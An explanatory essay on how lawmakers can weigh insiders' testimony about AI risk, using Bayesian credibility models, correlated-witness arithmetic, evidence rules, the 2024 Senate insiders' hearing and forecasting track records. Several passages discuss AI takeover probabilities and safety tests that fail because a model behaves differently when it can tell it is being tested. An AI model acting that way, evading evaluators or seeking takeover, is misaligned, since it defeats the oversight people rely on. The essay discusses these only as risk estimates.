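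This helps in judging a lawmaker's response to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes the senior Democrat on a congressional committee, who spoke anonymously in September 2026: "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker added that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility.

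The lawmaker is right to trust a witness less when he makes a claim that seems very unlikely. She can also consistently think he is probably wrong, since 14% is well below half. But she would be mistaken to conclude that his warning counts for nothing. In the model, his testimony makes him less credible and the claim more credible, because the listener cannot tell whether he is unreliable or the unlikely claim is true.

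Under Haenni and Hartmann's formula, trust in the witness falls only if the prior probability of danger is lower than the rate at which unreliable witnesses make the claim, a comparison the lawmaker did not mention. If unreliable people in his position would make such a claim only 2% of the time, and everything else is unchanged, his warning raises the probability of danger to about 73% and trust in him to about 71%. A congressional office that hears alarming predictions every week from people who want something may be right to assume a high rate, but it should assume a much lower one for a sober engineer reporting that a particular safeguard failed on a particular day.

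Discounting "anyone" who makes extreme predictions also goes wrong when several witnesses make them. If the lawmaker hears each witness separately, finds him not credible and forgets him, no number of witnesses could make a difference. In the model, a second independent witness of the same doubtful kind raises the probability of danger from 14% to 32%, and a third raises it to 59%. Trust in the first witness also rises, from 9% to 21% and then 39%, because others have confirmed the odd thing he said. In the same interview, however, the lawmaker admitted that Congress needs "a better handle" on AI and supported a select committee to study it.

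A member can also count the same doubt twice. After lowering her trust in the witness to 9%, she might go back and ask how far someone that unreliable should move her from 5%. She would get about 6%, which is wrong because the 14% already allows for the chance that he is unreliable. The lower trust applies to whatever he says next. If he then makes an unrelated claim that she thinks is as likely as not, she should go only to 55%, rather than the 75% she would have reached at her original level of trust. Even 55% may be too low, because in the model a witness is equally reliable about everything. A researcher could be a poor judge of the next decade and still remember accurately what happened in a meeting last March.

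### How people react to surprising claims

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins et al., 2018), the psychologist Ulrike Hahn and her colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They told 131 volunteers about speakers such as "Michael, who is a clinical nurse specialist" or "Michael, who is a drug addict", and asked them to rate each speaker's reliability from 0 to 10. The volunteers then read a claim by the speaker and rated him again. Some read that drinking plenty of fluids is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, while others read that Valium is.

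Expected claims raised the ratings by about half a point, and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.1 points. The researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people recruited online and found a similar rise after expected claims, but the fall after unexpected ones was too small to be sure of. In a third experiment, with 416 people, nobody mentioned reliability. Participants found a neutral claim about 0.6 points out of 10 less convincing when the same speaker had earlier said something unexpected rather than something expected.

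So the anonymous lawmaker's reaction is common, though perhaps not very strong. The volunteers had no proof that the surprising claims were false, but they found them less plausible and rated the speaker lower for making them. Collins and colleagues worry that this drives people apart, since each side hears the other say things it finds implausible, trusts it less, and then learns less from it next time.

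In two of the experiments, some participants who heard a claim from an unreliable speaker believed it less than before, which Bovens and Hartmann's model does not allow. That reaction makes sense only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true, which is a likelihood ratio below 1. Neither the executive nor the alarmed researcher normally fits this description. If an executive would call almost any model safe, his assurance is hardly any evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger. Likewise, a warning from a campaigner who would call any model dangerous is not evidence that the model is safe.

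### Hume's miracles, and priors that rest on little

The most famous argument for holding on to a low prior is Hume's argument about miracles. He held that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous. When someone says that he saw a dead man come back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the speaker is lying or has been deceived, or that the event happened. He then rejects the less probable option, which he calls "the greater miracle". He also mentions a Roman saying about a story too strange to believe even from Cato, a statesman famous for his honesty.

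For simple yes-or-no questions, this is good advice. *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (Millican, 2025) illustrates it with a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. If the test is right 99.9% of the time, only about one positive result in a thousand is correct, because false results are far more common than the condition. People tend to ignore how rare the condition is, a mistake psychologists call the base rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with spotting it.

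But Millican thinks the maxim fails in general, because it treats testimony of a given kind as equally strong whatever it reports. Richard Price, who attacked Hume in the 1760s, made the same assumption. He thought that if a witness is wrong one time in ten, anything the witness reports has a nine in ten chance of being true. Millican's counterexample is a newspaper that reports the result of a draw and is equally accurate whichever of four outcomes comes up. Its report is almost certainly right when it gives the most common outcome and almost certainly wrong when it gives the rarest. The reader needs to know how likely the newspaper was to print that particular result by mistake.

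Specific claims can therefore be more believable than they first appear. If a company runs 100 safety tests on a model and exactly one fails, the chance that it was test 37 is 1%. An insider then names test 37. If there is a 50% chance that he is reliable, and he would otherwise pick a test at random, the probability that test 37 failed rises to about 50%. If a second insider with the same chance of being reliable independently names test 37, it rises to about 99%, because two people guessing would rarely name the same wrong test. If the claim had instead started at 50% and had only one alternative, the same two witnesses would raise it to just 90%. Bovens and Hartmann call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in their chapter *Testimony* (2003). A vague warning of catastrophe gets no such benefit, because two people can easily give the same vague warning without either knowing anything.

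Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, disputes that Hume's argument belongs in this framework. He defends Hume against a Bayesian critic on the grounds that Hume did not think of the weight of evidence as a number.

A more practical objection is that a legislator's prior may rest on little evidence. Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thinks the prince "reasoned justly", since water had always been liquid in his experience, but the prince was wrong. In a footnote, Hume admits that people in Sumatra have never seen water in Russia in winter, so they cannot reasonably be sure what would happen to it there.

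A member who gives a very low probability to people losing control of AI is in much the same position as the prince. Every machine she has known stayed under human control, but none was more capable than the people running it. She might instead cite past predictions of technological disaster that did not come true. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success after n straight failures is 1 in n + 2, so eighteen failed predictions would give 5%. But this assumes that AI is comparable to earlier cases such as the millennium bug, which the witness disputes. The record also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

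None of this makes the probability high. A member whose prior came from films about killer robots has no better grounds than one who has never thought about the matter. But a prior based on little experience should be easy to move, and a member can improve hers before the hearing by reading test results or surveys of experts. If she instead raises her prior because of what the witness says, and then updates on his testimony as well, she counts the same evidence twice.

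### Why agreeing witnesses are seldom independent

In the earlier example, testimony from three engineers raised the member's belief to 77% if they were independent, but only to 17% if two of them were repeating the third. Two witnesses are *independent* to the extent that, once you know the truth, hearing one doesn't help you predict what the other will say. Engineers who have never spoken to each other may still not be independent, because they will make the same mistake if they both read the same faulty log.

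The *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, shows why independence matters so much. Suppose that jurors all have the same better-than-even chance of being right and that their errors are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right the larger the jury is, and the probability approaches certainty. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If insiders met these conditions, a legislator who heard a hundred barely competent ones agree could be almost sure of the answer.

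The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why this almost never holds. When something influences several people at once, their errors become correlated, so learning that one of them is wrong makes it more likely that the others are too. Insiders at AI companies share three obvious influences of this kind.

**Shared data.** Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that, as more jurors judge the same evidence, the chance of a correct majority approaches but cannot exceed the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Their example is a hair that the wind has blown from an innocent person to the scene of a crime. Adding jurors makes the jury more likely to read the evidence correctly, but the hair would still be misleading.

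Suppose everyone at the company relies on one internal test of whether the model is dangerous, and the test gives the right answer 80% of the time. If an engineer who misreads the result one time in five says the test found danger, the member should raise her probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 10%. As more of his colleagues agree, she can become surer that the test came out that way, but even a thousand of them cannot take her past about 17%. She would learn more from a second test of a different design than from all of those colleagues.

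New data does not help much if witnesses with the same training all interpret it with the same blind spot. Two teams could run separate tests and both wrongly report that a model is safe, because both assumed that it behaves the same whether or not it can tell it is being tested. People who worry about AI also share assumptions, since many of them learned about the subject from the same few papers. An outsider from computer security may know less about these models and still be more useful as a second witness, because she makes different mistakes.

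Witnesses from the same social circle may agree because they are influenced by the same persuasive colleague. One way to model this is to suppose that people follow an *opinion leader* some of the time and think for themselves otherwise. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates such models into ordinary correlations, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that people are always right or wrong together. In the simplest version, if two researchers each adopt a respected colleague's view three quarters of the time, and all three are equally accurate on their own, the correlation between the two researchers is about 0.56, even if they have never discussed the question with each other.

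Two executives from one company who use the same lawyers and approved talking points may give a committee the company's position twice.

But talking to colleagues also lets people catch each other's mistakes. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion* cites studies in which one person with a demonstrably correct answer persuades a mistaken majority. Engineers who have argued over a log for a week are probably more accurate than they would be if each had read it alone. The member should trust each of them more, but she should not combine their testimony as though each had found the answer separately.

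### How many witnesses a group of colleagues amounts to

A standard formula puts a number on this. If N people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then together they are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent people. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it for teams of AI agents that vote on an answer, but the arithmetic is the same for human witnesses:

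| Witnesses who agree | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between witnesses' errors is ρ, their combined testimony is never worth more than that of 1/ρ independent witnesses, however many testify. Clemen and Winkler (1985) called limits of this kind "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between AI researchers' errors. For comparison, INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, cites an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. At that level, nine witnesses like the first engineer would raise a 5% prior to very roughly 30%, while nine independent ones would raise it above 99.9%.

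Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings that Coxon and eight other researchers and executives made within 72 hours in September 2026. At least three of the eight were quoting Coxon's posts, and another was quoting one of those three. Some had worked at more than one of the same few companies. One, Anna Wang of Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers".

The number of independent witnesses among these nine depends on the claim. Nine is a reasonable count for the claim that some people who build AI sincerely fear it could kill everyone, because each is reporting on his or her own mind. Their testimony may not show how common the fear is, since those who speak up may not be typical. For the claim that AI really could kill everyone soon, one or two seems closer, because they are mostly interpreting the same research with the same ideas. A legislator who heard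 all nine could be confident about the first claim and only modestly more worried about the second.

People notice some kinds of dependence between informants more readily than others. Mercier and Morin (2019), in *Majority rules*, reviewed the experiments and found that people largely ignore bare statistics. Participants in one study paid no attention when told that forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.8. But most people do discount agreement when they can see its source, such as hearsay that all the informants rely on or a boss who told them what to say. Even then, they may not discount it enough. Like David Coady, Mercier and Morin think that a witness who repeats another's testimony can still add a little support for it. An engineer who knows the first witness's work well adds more than a spokesman does.

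So a committee will do better to ask each witness how he came to believe the claim, who else he heard it from, and what he knows that the others don't, than to ask in general terms whether he is independent. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of evidence of guilt, and each also knows a different piece of evidence of innocence. Each thinks the suspect is guilty because he knows two pieces of evidence for guilt and one for innocence, but together they have three for innocence and two for guilt.

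The same thing could happen with three engineers testifying about whether a model is dangerous. If every piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 in one direction or the other, each engineer alone would rightly raise the member's belief that it is dangerous from 5% to 17%. If she treated them as independent, she would end up at 77%, but if she got them to lay out everything they knew, she would end up at about 1%. The error could just as easily go the other way if all three had read the same reassuring summary and each had seen one different thing go wrong.

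## What an insider is in a position to know

An engineer who tells a committee everything she knows will mix what she saw with what she heard and what she expects. For each claim, a legislator can ask whether the witness was in a *position to know*, which takes both access and competence. *Access* means she was somewhere she could find out, such as in the meeting or at the keyboard during the test. *Competence* means she could understand what she found. A receptionist who overhears an argument about a launch may lack the competence to follow it, while a professor of machine learning who could interpret the test log lacks access if he has never seen it.

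Both vary from claim to claim, and access goes out of date. A researcher who resigned in February knows a good deal about how the company makes decisions, but most of what he knows about a model announced in September comes from reading. A witness who had no way to find out whether a claim was true would probably have made it either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, however honest he is.

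### How courts screen witnesses

American federal courts have separate rules for what a witness saw and what an expert thinks. Under Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an ordinary witness may testify to something only if there is enough evidence for a jury to find that he has personal knowledge of it. This requirement is easy to meet, since his own account of how he knows can be enough, but it keeps out guesses and office gossip. Rule 702 lets a qualified expert give opinions about things he never saw, but the side that calls him must show that, more likely than not, his expertise will help the jury, he has enough facts or data, his methods are reliable, and he has applied them reliably to the case.

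Judges deciding whether an expert's method is reliable start from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In that case, the Supreme Court suggested asking whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method errs, whether there are standards for its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) added that a judge need not admit an opinion when only the expert's say-so connects it to the data. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the scrutiny in *Daubert* to experts who rely on experience, in that case a man who judged why a tyre had burst by looking at it and feeling it.

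Most of what insiders say about the next decade would have difficulty meeting these tests. Alex Turner's estimate of a "roughly one in three" chance of an AI takeover does not come from a method with a known error rate, and neither does an executive's assurance that everything will be fine.

A committee has no such filter. The rules bind courts, nobody at a hearing represents the other side, and only the chair, who usually invited the witness, can cut him off. This is reasonable because a legislature, unlike a jury, has to act on things that haven't happened yet. If it excluded opinions without a known error rate, it would have almost nobody to hear from about the future of AI. Members can still turn the rules into questions. "How do you know that?" serves the purpose of Rule 602, and "What did you work it out from, and how often has that method been right?" covers most of Rule 702.

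### The Senate hearing of September 2024

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the "Insiders' Perspectives" hearing, opened it by telling the four witnesses that they had seen "firsthand" how AI companies dealt with safety. According to Hendrix's transcript (2024), they had seen firsthand only part of what they went on to describe.

The claim that depended most on inside access came from Saunders (2024), who said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that for long periods at OpenAI he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Nobody outside the company could have known this, and his three years on the technical staff made him competent to judge it. He did not say that he had tried, so the claim is partly an inference, but the company's security records could confirm or refute it. He also said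 that departing staff were given an agreement under which they would lose their equity unless they promised not to criticise OpenAI, and a committee could ask for that document.

Helen Toner's best example was harder to classify. She said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. She was on OpenAI's board of directors at the time, but she was under confidentiality obligations and attributed the story to press reports, so a listener couldn't tell whether she was confirming it or repeating it. Her second example, a rushed launch of a voice assistant, happened after she had left the board, so she had no more access than any other reader of the news.

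Margaret Mitchell, formerly at Google, and David Evan Harris, who worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent Meta from 2018 to 2023, both said that safety work hurts people's careers because nobody gets promoted for preventing a disaster. Mitchell was describing her own field at Google, but she left in 2021, before ChatGPT. Harris was partly repeating what a friend of a friend had told him. Still, they described the same incentive at different companies, which is decent evidence that it is common in the industry.

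Employees don't always know what their company is doing. Harris, an outsider to Hugging Face, told the senators that the company, where Mitchell was chief ethics scientist, still hosted copies of an image generator trained on data containing child abuse images. Mitchell, testifying in a personal capacity, replied that she hadn't known.

Several claims that sounded like inside information were public. Saunders said that OpenAI's new model, o1, had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning gold. OpenAI had announced the model days earlier, seven months after he resigned, so he was presumably relying on the announcement. The announced result was less impressive than his summary, because the model reached the gold-medal score when it could submit 10,000 attempts per problem but placed in the 49th percentile with the 50 that human contestants get. When Blumenthal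 asked whether safety teams had shrunk at every company, Harris cited an advocacy group's report and news about Twitter. The one thing he said he had observed himself was that TikTok had been hiring.

The judgements of conduct were more contestable. Saunders said that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". His access gave him examples of what the company did, but a senator can judge as well as he can how much rigour it owed the public. Toner separated the two questions clearly when Senator Josh Hawley read her Sam Altman's earlier testimony that OpenAI tests its systems extensively before release, and asked whether it was accurate. She said that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, and that the real question was how much testing is enough. Her answer to that question relied on a forecast, because she said that whether OpenAI was doing enough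 depended on how fast its research progressed. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong.

The witnesses claimed less about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive than the chair, Blumenthal, who had already told the room that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". OpenAI uses the term for AI that acts largely on its own and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Saunders thought it "plausible" that a company could build it in as little as three years. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, reported that many people inside the companies expected human-level AI within 10 or 20 years and some within one to three, but said that she did not know herself. Mitchell said that she didn't know what human-level intelligence would mean for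 an AI system, and Harris, a sociologist by training, said that AGI was not his area.

Toner's statement is still useful as an observation of what her contacts believed. It counts against the theory that companies talk about AGI only to impress investors, and a survey of staff could check it. It is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Most of the witnesses' advice did not depend on the answer. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight* (2024), written by someone who attended, identifies whistleblower protection, research and training, and independent oversight as the recurring recommendations. Harris said he had almost no policy disagreements with the researchers who worry about extinction.

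### How well experts forecast

Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a layperson has about an expert, but experts have a poor record as forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored more than 80,000 of their probability estimates. Specialists did little better in their own field than well-informed people from other fields, and simple formulas that extended recent trends beat both groups. Outcomes that the experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time. The experts whom journalists quoted most tended to be less accurate, which matters when a committee chooses witnesses.

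Tetlock later helped run a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies, in which a small group of volunteers he called *superforecasters* kept beating everyone else. They reportedly outdid intelligence analysts with access to classified information, though part of that lead may have come from a better way of combining many people's forecasts. If the result holds even roughly, secret information helps less with prediction than most people would guess.

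Unlike politics, AI has fairly smooth trends. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on global risks for forecasts about AI and other subjects. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across all the questions that had come due by then, on AI and other subjects, neither group was clearly more accurate.

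Experts' forecasts can also change a lot in a short time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey in which researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116. Full automation also requires economic deployment, but 69 years is a long time for that, and the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap.

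The institute now runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The panel's median figures don't show how much the experts disagreed. Their disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts.

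The panel's most recent update on AGI is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming they would, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Questions about what a panel will agree on are easy to misread. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* had already found an error in how the institute presented an earlier question of this kind, and the institute revised its report.

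Experts and superforecasters in the same survey also predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

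The outside panels have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress, which gives some support to insiders who expected it to be faster. But this doesn't show that the insiders with the fastest forecasts are right. A panel that is wrong about next year's test scores could still be right that automating every desk job will take decades.

### Dated forecasts and what happened

Dario Amodei's July 2023 testimony is easier to check than most because it gave a timeframe and a reason for its forecast. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether AI could help people misuse biology, and found that the models of the time could fill in some of the hard steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) warned of a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all of them within two to three years, "if appropriate guardrails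 and mitigations are not put in place".

The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Amodei left out that condition when he summarised his statement aloud under oath. Blumenthal, who had read the written statements, had already told the hearing that several witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, perhaps less.

Inside access gave Amodei the study, but he extrapolated the rest of the forecast from trends that outsiders could follow. He said that an AI system's power depends roughly on the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the algorithms. At the growth rates he gave, the product would rise 6-fold to 20-fold a year. Simple rules of this kind beat Tetlock's experts. But the arithmetic doesn't show how much power a system would need to fill in the missing steps.

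The forecast was for some time between July 2025 and July 2026. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some of its next models to reach its "high" level of biological risk, at which a model could help people with little scientific training. The next month, OpenAI began treating one of its products as having reached that level. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it could substantially help a person with only basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons of a known kind. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In July 2026, exactly three years after the testimony, Anthropic treated its new model Claude Opus 5 as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion about a more capable model in June, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the safety report on that model, called the verdict on novel weapons "a much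 less clear judgment than for previous models".

These ratings are partly precautions. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes even the lower threshold. The ratings also come from the company whose chief executive made the forecast. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of one later rating, notes that the verdict on novel weapons depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour, which outsiders would find hard to repeat.

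The best independent evidence suggests the opposite. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and the novices could not tell that they were wrong.

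But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models tested were from the very start of the period Amodei was talking about.

The evidence on his forecast is mixed. By July 2026, his own company treated its models as able to give significant help with known weapons, a large change from the 2023 finding. But nobody has shown publicly that AI can fill in all the missing steps for a novice. The absence of an attack is weak evidence either way, because he had warned only about what would happen without safeguards, and the companies put safeguards in place.

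Saunders's three-year window for AGI ends in September 2027. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he won't strictly have been wrong, since he only called it plausible. At the end of the hearing, he also gave a probability of 10% or more that an AI system capable of catastrophe would exist within roughly three years. If one accepts OpenAI's own rating, such a system existed within two years. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Saunders had named unprecedented cyberattacks as one of the dangers.

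One success is only weak evidence that 10% was the right number. The event was ten times as probable on Saunders's estimate as on an estimate of 1%, so it favours his over that one by 10 to 1. But it also favours an estimate of 90% over his by 9 to 1. If nothing dangerous had appeared, the 1% estimate would have been favoured over his only slightly (0.99 against 0.90). Seeing nothing happen once therefore does very little to discredit a warning that something has a small chance of happening, and a legislator should know this before she credits or mocks such a warning.

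Daniel Kokotajlo made his most successful forecast before he became an insider. He published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story, in August 2021, the year before he joined OpenAI and more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In it, he anticipated models that reason step by step in writing, $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. He was much less accurate about society. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened only to a limited extent.

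His second scenario, *AI 2027*, published with four co-authors in April 2025, has AI taking over coding at the leading company in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. Those dates have not arrived yet. The scenario also has AI speeding up algorithmic research by 50% in early 2026 and tripling its pace in early 2027. In autumn 2026, Anthropic said that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. That is consistent with the 50% speedup but leaves very little time to reach the tripling.

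The forecasters have also changed their predictions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and two colleagues moved their dates later during 2025, and that he and one of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, which he leads, moved the dates slightly earlier still. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but it lets a witness claim to have been roughly right whatever happens unless someone records each forecast and its date. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that AI would do the whole AI research process by the end of 2028, a forecast that a committee could record and check.

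Insiders who expect slow progress give fewer dates, perhaps because they can say "decades away" without naming one. An exception is Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In January 2022, he said that no model trained only on text, not even "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 answered questions like this easily the following year. Two later forecasts have not yet reached their dates. In January 2025, LeCun said that something better would replace the current kind of language model in three to five years. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AI agents that could work like a human employee were about a decade away.

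Forecasts of fast progress have also been wrong. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That didn't happen for software in general, though in September 2026 Kokotajlo told the Senate that AI wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: *What 2026 Looks Like* | August 2021 | 2022–2026 | Mixed: strong on technology, weak on society |
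| LeCun: text alone will never teach simple physics | January 2022 | No date | Refuted |
| Amodei: AI may fill in all the missing steps for biological attacks | July 2023 | July 2025–July 2026 | Mixed |
| Saunders: AGI plausible in as little as three years | September 2024 | September 2027 | Not yet due |
| Saunders: at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous | September 2024 | September 2027 | Borne out early, on OpenAI's own rating |
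| LeCun: something better replaces today's language models | January 2025 | 2028–2030 | Not yet due |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June–September 2025 | Mixed: late, and only at some companies |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors: *AI 2027* | April 2025 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Karpathy: agents that work like employees | October 2025 | About 2035 | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo: 50% chance of fully automated AI research | September 2026 | End of 2028 | Not yet due |

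These are forecasts that people remember, so they can't give a success rate, but they suggest that inside access has contributed less to the good ones than one might expect. Kokotajlo wrote his best forecast as an outsider, and Amodei extended trends that others could see. Access helps most with the starting point, because an insider may know what an unreleased model can already do. This probably gives the insider a real advantage in forecasting the next few months, though it is worth much less over ten years.

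### What a stated chance of catastrophe can report

Headlines repeat insiders' probabilities of disaster, but these estimates refer to different events. In a footnote to her written statement, Toner quoted Amodei's estimate of 10–25% that something would go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Turner's one in three was for an AI takeover. Other people's figures are for human extinction, which is narrower than either. Some figures are for this century and others have no date. Speakers often don't make clear whether they assume that governments will act on the warning. The percentages alone therefore may not show whether two witnesses agree, even when both say 20%.

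A figure like one in three can show how worried the speaker is. If he is sincere, he doesn't think the danger is negligible. A legislator learns something new if the people building a technology privately give such odds while their companies publicly reassure everyone.

An insider's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe is a judgment, not a measurement. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain has done so on hundreds of days, and anyone can count how often it rained. There is no such record of past civilisations that built superhuman AI. A good record on near-term questions doesn't show whose long-term estimate is right, either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each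 other, but the gap hardly closed. Participants' accuracy about the following three years had no clear connection with how much long-term risk they saw.

The probability an insider gives in public may not be their own estimate. In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google the year before, said that he personally put the existential risk above 50%, but usually gave a lower figure because other experts were less worried. A legislator who averages his public figure with the other experts' figures counts their opinions twice.

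A legislator will learn more by asking for the probabilities behind a witness's overall estimate of the risk of an AI takeover than by asking for the estimate alone. Suppose a witness thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds AI much more capable than people by 2045, a 60% chance that such an AI would pursue aims its developers did not intend, and a 70% chance that it would then succeed in taking over. Multiplying these gives about 34%. A colleague who puts the second number at 10% but agrees with the other two gets about 6%.

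A researcher who has spent years testing whether models follow their developers' intentions may know something about the second number, and the committee can ask what his tests found. He is in a much weaker position to know the third, which depends on how armies, power companies and governments would respond.

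## Whether legislators can tell an honest or accurate witness by watching

A witness who is able to know the truth may still say something false because he is lying or mistaken. He is *sincere* if he believes what he says and *accurate* if what he says is true, and he can be one without being the other. An engineer may sincerely describe a failed safety test but mix up which version of the model failed. An executive may call his new model dangerous to impress investors, while privately thinking it harmless, when the model is in fact dangerous.

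American courts expect people to judge witnesses partly by watching them. In one standard instruction, judges tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand", and committee members naturally do the same. Psychologists have tested this ability for decades and found that people have very little of it.

### Spotting lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 statements, half of which were lies. The statements were usually on video and less than a minute long. On average, people were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

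Suppose a member thinks there is a 10% chance that a witness is lying about a safety test. If she is as good a judge as the people in these experiments, her impression of him should barely change that estimate. She should raise it to about 12% if he seems to be lying and lower it to about 9% if he seems honest.

Professionals are no better than ordinary people at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo found 20 direct comparisons between ordinary people and those whose jobs expose them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. The professionals did very slightly worse, by a fortieth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance. The comparisons did not include legislators, but there is no obvious reason they would be an exception. Some researchers have reported unusual talent in particular groups, including Secret Service agents, but *The effect of statement type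 and repetition on deception detection* notes that critics have attributed those results to a statistical fluke.

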